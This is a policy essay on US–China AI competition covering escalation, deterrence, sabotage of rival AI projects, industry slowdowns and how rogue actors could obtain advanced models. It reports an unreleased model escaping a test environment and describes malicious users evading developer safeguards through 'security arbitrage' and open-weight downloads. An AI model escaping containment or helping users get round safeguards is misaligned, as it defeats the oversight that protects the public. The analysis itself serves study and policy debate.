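Suppose Chinese planners learn that American software can select targets in minutes instead of hours. They now expect less warning of an attack, so they let local commanders respond sooner and allow software to begin some responses. American planners notice and do the same. If two drones then collide near Taiwan, each side's forces may already be reacting before anyone senior knows it was an accident. Both sides wanted only to avoid being caught unprepared, as in any security dilemma.

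Commanders may formally keep the final decision but lose much of their control. Liao told VOA that, without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer with thirty seconds to accept or reject a recommendation can do little more than trust it.

The worst case is a government letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note a partial precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could help launch missiles if an attack killed the leadership. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, because they have the most reason to fear that a first strike would disarm them.

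AI can also misinterpret a situation that people grasp intuitively. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few and correctly reported it as a false alarm. A modern system might have had better data, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an adversary can deliberately mislead AI, and that AI partly inherits the biases of the people whose data trained it.

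Faster analysis doesn't have to lead to a faster decision. If software cuts twelve minutes of analysis to two, an officer can either act ten minutes sooner or spend those ten minutes checking. When a ship is defending itself against a missile, acting sooner is usually the only sensible choice, but a president whose submarines can survive an attack has no such need to hurry. The danger therefore depends less on the software's speed than on whether each country expects its weapons to survive a first strike.

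### Misjudging who is stronger

Governments can't count AI from satellite photographs the way they count missiles and ships, and even its developers' tests of what it can do are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues worry that two countries could therefore both go to war expecting to win.

The political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen in a well-known 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In a simple version, the United States and China dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The United States believes it would win with probability p, and China believes that it would win with probability q. War would cost them a and b. The United States will accept any peaceful share above p − a, and China will accept any share above q − b. No division satisfies both if

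p + q − 1 > a + b

If they agree about their chances, p + q is 1 and the left side is zero, so a peaceful bargain always exists. But if the United States puts its chances at 70%, China puts its own at 60%, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, the United States will insist on at least 0.6 and China on at least 0.5. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the 1 there is to divide.

AI could increase this kind of disagreement because so much of its military value is secret. One government may be counting on a cyber weapon that the other has already learned to block. Rendall and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a country enters a confrontation unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems. Telling the rival the truth would often resolve the disagreement, but the rival would then repair the flaw and the advantage would be lost.

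The formula also shows why nuclear weapons discourage deliberate war. The left side can never be more than 1. If each country expects to lose more in a nuclear war than the whole prize is worth, the right side is above 2, and no amount of overconfidence would make either choose nuclear war. They might still choose a smaller war if both wrongly expect it to stay small.

AI might sometimes reduce misjudgement. Better analysis of satellite images could help each side see what the other has, and Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help monitor arms agreements. Both uses are most helpful for objects that a camera can see, which excludes AI models.

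### Attacking before it is too late

A country can also go to war when both sides agree about their relative strength, if it expects to become much weaker. Suppose China has an even chance of winning a war today, but an American superintelligence would cut that chance to 10%. If the stakes are worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war now gives China an expected 0.4. If China waits, the United States would later concede at most 0.2 to avoid a war. The United States could promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger, so China does better by attacking now. In this example, a preventive attack is worthwhile whenever the expected fall in a country's chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

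Uncertainty about AI makes such an attack less attractive. If China thinks that the American project has only a one in four chance of success, waiting could be worth as much as 0.5, which is more than it would get by fighting:

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

Here 0.6 is the most that the United States would concede if the balance stayed the same.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were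 visibly going through an intelligence explosion, because the uncertainty that favours waiting would then largely disappear.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is already a possible cause of war between the US and China. China claims the island, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war would probably stop production even if nobody bombed the factories, because they depend on imported chemicals, spare parts and foreign engineers.

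Some people argue that Taiwan's chip factories protect it, because a war would hurt both the United States and China. That protection weakens as Washington keeps more of the best chips from China, because China then has less to lose than the United States if the factories close. A Chinese leader who feared an American lead in AI might then see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow it down. TSMC also now makes advanced chips in Arizona, so the United States will gradually have less to lose in Taiwan, and Taiwan may wonder whether Washington will remain as willing to defend it.

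Rendall and colleagues argue only that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. This does not mean that chips would be the main cause of a war, since Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The case for preventive attack depends on AI giving one side a decisive advantage, which against a nuclear power would mean the ability to prevent retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence.

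Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in a 2025 RAND collection, that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A country that fears for its launchers can build more, move them more often or add decoys. One that faces a missile defence can fire more missiles or deliver its warheads another way. Rendall and colleagues also cite Fearon's practical objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before armed forces can use them. A rival would probably see new factories and tests in the years this takes, and have time to respond.

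The arithmetic favours a country defending its nuclear deterrent over an attacker trying to eliminate it. Outside estimates credit China with roughly 600 warheads. If an attacker could destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability, six would still get through on average. If failures are independent, a 90% chance of stopping all 600 would require about 99.98% reliability for each warhead. The attacker would also have to trust a system it had never used in a real war, in which one hidden flaw could let dozens of warheads through together.

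A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But such a method would have to exist, work the first time and remain secret from the other side. Fearon's argument seems convincing for the systems that anyone can now describe, and it gives both governments a reason to wait. They may not follow it in a crisis, though. Rendall and colleagues say that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a country quicker to fire.

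### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a country believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage, it could try to stop the project without starting a war. This is the idea behind *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. They describe a form of deterrence in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

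They argue that a rival has reason to stop such a project whether the developers would keep control of a superintelligence or lose it. A government that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to start. The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Bombing a data centre would be among the most severe steps.

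Sabotage is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. The fear of nuclear retaliation can prevent an attack, even though the retaliation itself would come afterward, but sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds. The saboteur must detect the project, have a clear threshold for action, make the sabotage work in time and keep the victim from responding with a wider war.

Weaknesses in these steps compound. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of detecting a secret Chinese project, a 70% chance of deciding to act if it detects one, and a 60% chance of stopping the project if it acts. The project then survives about two times in three. Even if all three chances were 90%, it would survive more than a quarter of the time. A government that expected enormous gains might well try such a project, especially if failure meant losing only some computers.

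Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), object that governments know little about how far a rival's AI has progressed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies and hackers to provide this information. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or an AI that is developing its own successor. A spy inside the company would be far more useful, but companies in both countries are now trying harder to keep spies out.

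David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that for the proposal to work, the threshold must be clear to both sides and early enough to leave time for action. The original paper's main concern is AI that improves AI with little human help. Companies approach that point gradually, so one government may think its project is still well short of it while the other is preparing to attack. An earlier limit, perhaps on computing power, would be easier to check but would also forbid a good deal of harmless work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two governments to tell each other which projects they consider threatening, which would help if both were honest.

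Developers can recover from sabotage by keeping copies of a model's weights in several places, restoring damaged files and moving work to other data centres. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, yet Iran continued enriching uranium. Supporters of the proposal can reply that saboteurs may strike repeatedly and that a delay of some months might be enough for negotiations. This reply is reasonable for a slow project but much weaker for a sudden intelligence explosion, the case that worries supporters most.

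The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the arrangement would be stable, because it gives each side reasons to attack first and could turn a dispute over AI into a larger war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer this partly by putting less violent measures lower on the escalation ladder. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But the milder measures are the most likely to fail. Bombing might succeed, but a threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe, and this seems the most serious problem with the proposal.

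*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics later in 2025, argues that an imperfect deterrent can still be better than an unrestrained race. The 2025 strategy paper also argues that governments already have incentives to sabotage each other's AI projects. Those incentives are a good reason for Washington and Beijing to discuss how each would react to the other's projects, but a much weaker reason to count on sabotage to keep the peace, particularly when an attack by an unidentified third party could look like the rival's work.

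### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments took a smaller step when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's published summary, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, that Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding there that month. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, so Bessent's account is the main evidence of what the two presidents agreed.

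Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a weaker commitment. If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones choose their own targets, a person has launched the operation, but no one has been involved in each decision to fire. The weaker commitment would not restrict most of Hegseth's plans.

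| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions involving AI, or perhaps only the launch of major operations |
| Published text | The White House's summary of the meeting | None after the talks |
| Left open | Whether AI may provide the warnings and advice that a leader relies on | What counts as "major", and how much a person must do to be "involved" |
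| Outside check | None announced | None announced |

Both understandings are hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos, but neither country is likely to show the other the software that controls its weapons, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. Even with full access, an inspector could confirm that a person has to press a button without learning whether that person ever refuses. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition over AI and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

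A shared rule can still be useful without inspections, because it gives officers on both sides a reason to object if their superiors propose handing a decision to a machine. Neither country has much incentive to cheat on nuclear weapons, since neither gains much from letting software start a nuclear war. The incentive is stronger in conventional fighting, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. Liao says analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. Officers from the two countries could work through such scenarios together without revealing any code, and they would soon find out whether they mean the same thing by a "major" operation.

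## Whether the rivalry outweighs commercial and technical forces

Military planners have an obvious reason to watch China, but the companies that build frontier models answer mainly to investors and customers. Two of the strongest, OpenAI and Anthropic, are competitors based in the same city. One way to compare the US–China rivalry with these other pressures is to ask which decisions about AI would have gone differently if China had the same army, economy and government as today, but no company that could build a frontier model now or in the near future.

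### A world without Chinese frontier developers

Without the US–China rivalry, AI would probably advance at much the same speed. In 2015, two years before China published its national plan, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. When ChatGPT threatened Google's search business in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft soon invested billions more in OpenAI. No Chinese company had a comparable product at the time. Without Chinese competitors, American developers would lose an argument for quick permits, but they could charge more, because cheap Chinese models hold prices down.

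Without competition from China, safety effort would also change little from day to day, since each American developer would still have American rivals close behind. But politicians would find a compulsory slowdown easier to justify, because nobody could object that China would use the time to catch up.

Openness would change more without Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The test is weak here because it removes these companies' work as well as American fear of them. Some American companies would still publish models for commercial reasons. Amazon recently released an open-weight model, Ergo, which Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) links to the company's wish to make AI cheaper to run.

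Without Chinese AI developers to compete with, the Pentagon would still study Ukraine and plan for a large Chinese navy. But it would worry less about an enemy whose software decides faster than its own, so it would have less reason to accept unproven systems. Rules on access to computing power would change most, because American officials designed the chip controls with China in mind and would otherwise hardly care who rents computers in Malaysia.

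| Decision | Likely change without Chinese frontier developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Small, unless a government is considering a slowdown | Investors and American competitors would still demand progress |
| Safety effort | Small in daily practice, larger in law | The closest rivals are American, but opponents of regulation would lose an argument |
| Openness | Large | Many strong open-weight models would not exist |
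| Military use | Moderate | China's ships and missiles, and the lessons of Ukraine, would remain |
| Access to chips and models | Very large | Most chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers |

These are judgements, and the first two are the hardest to defend because American companies and officials constantly say they are racing China. But how they spend their money is better evidence of their motives than what they say.

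### Who pays for AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The US government spends roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research. That and the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare, much of it for drones, equal about 8% of what the four companies planned to invest.

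The state funds a larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would invest between $84 billion and $98 billion in AI that year, with about $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from large internet companies. Rivalry could therefore influence Chinese investment more directly than American investment. But even $98 billion is about a quarter of what the four American companies invested in 2025.

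The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and some of it is outside the United States. Executives might also build data centres partly out of patriotism. But companies have borrowed heavily to build them, and lenders expect to be repaid whatever China does. Világgazdaság, a Hungarian business daily, puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The largest cloud and data-centre companies account for $279 billion of that, over two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025.

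Some lenders are already nervous. Over three months, the credit-risk premium rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in, on revenue of $35 billion. It would have to cut its computing quickly if investors stopped covering that gap, but would have no financial need to change course if every Chinese developer closed.

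However, developing AI faster is not always more profitable. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion paid for training, research and free users, among other things. Anthropic could therefore become more profitable by slowing down, as long as its customers did not leave for a competitor that kept up its pace.

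### The closest rivals are American

That condition explains a change Anthropic made in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which safeguards its models need. Earlier versions promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

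Any strong competitor can prevent such a pause, so the nearest one matters most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are seldom more than 6–12 months behind them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. If Amodei is right, Anthropic would usually lose its lead over OpenAI long before its lead over DeepSeek.

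A rival that is further behind can still matter if it is hostile enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities limits its safety effort to its lead over a rival divided by that rival's enmity (Δ/e). With several rivals, the leader's safety effort has to stay below the smallest of these ratios.

Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. Dividing each rival's gap by its enmity gives 0.4 for the American and 0.3 for the Chinese. The lower ratio limits the leader's safety effort, so removing the Chinese rival would let the leader raise that effort from 0.3 to 0.4 and reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 60%. But if the American rival's enmity were 0.5, its ratio would be 0.2, and removing the Chinese rival would make no difference. Because the Chinese rival is three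 times as far behind, it sets the limit only if its enmity is more than three times the American rival's.

Nobody has measured this hostility, but competition between American companies has high commercial stakes. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new capability could help justify a higher price, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). A company that holds back a finished model can also lose some of its lead. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei later said it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

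### What larger models and automated research contribute

Investors would not pay for ever larger models if the models did not keep improving. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for how well a model predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average prediction error, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. No model can remove the first term, because text is never completely predictable. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has an error of about 1.94, of which about 0.25 is avoidable. Using ten times as much computing, split evenly between a larger model and more text, removes about 29% of that avoidable error.

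Other researchers have since disputed the exact constants, but executives need only a rough forecast of the improvement before they commit the money. The same formula applies in China and the United States, which explains why companies in both countries build larger models, but not why American companies can afford so many more chips.

Automated research may now matter as much as size. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors.

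This kind of progress also makes people more afraid of losing to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect automated research to turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. It cites Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner as examples. The doctrine requires more than fast progress, because if two developers follow the same path three months apart, the one behind stays three months behind. Faster progress does, however, widen the gap in ability between them. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable.

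So the technology strengthens the other pressures, because the prospect of faster research gives companies more to gain from beating their competitors and governments more to fear from China.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies said they wanted to slow down and the US government objected, which tested these explanations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

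On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the pace at which models improve. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

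Public incidents and doubts about their own systems were enough to make leading companies pause without waiting for China to agree. If the rivalry had mattered more than everything else, OpenAI would have kept training while it repaired its safeguards, and Altman would have rejected Amodei's plan.

Trump refused to support a slowdown, citing the lead over China, but Business Day also quotes his complaint that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he thinks the dangers are imaginary, he has no reason to slow down even without a rival. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Congress was divided and that Trump's allies thought the warnings were overblown or self-serving. Rivalry with China was therefore one of several obstacles to government action, and the government might not have acted even without it.

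Amodei's second step needed government action. He noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products. Without Trump's help, companies could still pause individually, but pausing together was much harder.

Trump did accept a weaker measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so Trump could sign it without giving up any of the lead he wanted to protect.

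Anthropic went further on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but an eighth to a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over China. Competition with OpenAI therefore gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to delay than competition with China, yet it delayed anyway. The February policy did not require a company with such a small lead to delay.

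How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. It had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs also continued. However, more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, and the company could face legal trouble if it misled investors about the delay.

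Rivalry may have contributed to the delay. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect the model's weights from theft, and foreign governments are among the most likely thieves. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also asked in his September essay for better protection against theft, tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, to keep Beijing from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

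But rivalry limits how long an American slowdown can last. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. If safety work took three years and the lead were one year, the other two years would have to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by hard negotiation. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

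The argument about China therefore mainly concerns whether the country could stop for three years, and has little bearing on a six-week stop by a company.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

This limit on a slowdown matters only if China would use the time to overtake the United States. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting world dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

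*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies used the story. One co-author summarizes much of it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company at the time, Scale AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after the 2025 inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war".

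Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organization New America, described the incentive to invoke China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms".

A company can profit from a true warning, so these motives are not evidence of what China is or isn't doing. The sceptics' evidence about Beijing is more useful. Transformer notes that the AI Plus programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's new five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Its main planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread through an economy without giving one country permanent control. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one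 project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks an AI must be able to act in the physical world. A project based on his view might compete with American laboratories while using different methods.

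Paul Triolo, the consultant who thinks controls have sped up Chinese self-reliance, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that researchers first proposed limits on computing power to prevent misuse of AI, including by terrorists. He says Washington came to see China as the main danger and turned the idea against it around 2021 and 2022. He adds that China's leading developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

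Evidence of ambition is stronger among Chinese companies than in government plans. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Transformer concedes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have similar goals, but argues that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

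Zhipu is a small company, so Alibaba is a fairer comparison. In 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is less than $18 billion a year, about a tenth of the average for the four American companies. But the export controls make low spending a poor measure of ambition. The 3.4 million advanced chips that Chinese companies applied to buy in six months would cost about $100 billion, assuming $30,000 each. Even if some of those requests were inflated, and many of the chips would have run video recommendations or chatbots, these companies would clearly spend far more if they could.

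Some American critics of the race accept that the two countries are competing. Graylin, for example, questions in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly criticizes Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. The sceptics have a good case that Beijing is not running a national project to build superintelligence, but a weaker one that nobody in China is trying to build it. Beijing might also change its plans quickly if it learned that a Chinese company was close.

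### Can a false belief start a race?

The RAND model of two countries shows how a mistaken belief could cause a real race. In the version with a high cost of acceleration, the United States holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will. Suppose China is willing to hold back, but stories about a secret Chinese project reduce American confidence to 60%. The United States accelerates. China sees this and accelerates too, because it would rather race than be left behind. American officials can then point to China's programme as proof that they were right, although China would not have started it if the United States had held back.

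Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Soviet build-up was partly a response to American missiles, but Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis.

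There is some evidence of this effect in AI. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told her group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The Cairo Review article calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy and cites Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

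American talk cannot explain all of China's effort. By 2018, before most American officials were discussing AGI, Xi wanted China to lead in core AI technologies, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to copy ChatGPT. American actions have probably affected Beijing more than American talk, since chip controls did damage that Chinese officials could see.

The same problem makes it difficult for an American company to signal restraint. Amodei's September plan combined a slower pace with tighter limits on China's chips. China's state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei had proposed global coordination as his third step, but under his plan China would also have to accept a disadvantage in the meantime, which would strengthen the suspicions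 of a Chinese official who already saw American policy as containment.

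## How rogue actors could obtain advanced AI

The US and China can bargain with each other about AI, but not with most rogue actors. A six-month lead over China also gives little protection from someone who needs only one working copy of a dangerous model. How a rogue actor might get that copy depends a good deal on who they are.

### From lone individuals to outlaw states

| Type | Usual aim | Money and skill | What might deter them |
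|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Revenge, ideology or notoriety | Little money; skill from none to expert | Arrest, unless they expect to die or stay anonymous |
| Criminal group | Profit | Sometimes millions of dollars; can hire specialists | Prison and seized money, if police can reach them |
| Terrorist organization | Political or religious change through fear | Varies widely; few have scientists | Little fear of punishment, but some fear of failing |
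| State-backed proxy | Its own profit and its sponsor's goals | Often has the sponsor's money, tools and protection | Pressure on the sponsor, if anyone can prove the link |
| Outlaw state | Survival of the regime, money, weapons | A national budget and professional hackers | Retaliation and, less reliably, sanctions |

Few groups have both great ability and a wish to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was one exception, with wealth and trained scientists. A gang that extorts hospitals wants victims who can pay, so a pandemic would not serve its purpose. Outlaw states have the skill but could lose their country by using it. AI worries governments partly because it might give skill to people who until now have had only the motive.

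Rogue actors would not need much money to obtain advanced AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform all but the best human programmers. He thinks small groups may now be able to do what once required a sophisticated military organization.

Another contributor, Qi Haotian, cautions against drawing a firm line between states and everyone else. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people all cross borders, and private companies and individual developers often work somewhere between government regulation and non-state use. Hacking shows how blurred the line can be. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company. Prosecutors said they sometimes broke into computers at the request of Chinese security agencies, and sometimes on their own initiative, hoping to sell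 those agencies what they found.

Qi also argues that ability alone is a poor guide to danger. He expects the worst cases to occur where AI help is available and oversight is weak, such as in a badly supervised laboratory or a country whose police can't trace an attack.

### Using a public service

Most people use frontier models through a website or app, while the model itself runs on the developer's computers. A malicious user needs an account, a way to pay and, if the developer checks identities, a false identity.

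The developer keeps much of the control. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen questions and answers with separate programs called classifiers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. When someone finds a weakness, the developer can correct it for every user at once. It can also reserve its most capable models for customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted defenders, who used it to look for flaws in critical software.

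If one company turns a user away, the user can try another. Zheng Lefeng, also writing for Brookings, uses the term "security arbitrage" for malicious users choosing whichever country's models or rules are least restrictive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was still available only as a service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

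Rivalry makes this route easier when it pushes a developer to release a model before it has finished testing the safeguards, though American companies' closest competitors are usually other American companies. Rivalry with China can also make the route harder, because identity checks meant to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models would also catch some criminals.

### Downloading an open-weight model

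A rogue actor can run an open-weight model without an account with the developer, given a large enough computer. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $580 a day. Most individuals could not afford that for long, but a criminal group easily could, and companies that host open models charge far less for small jobs.

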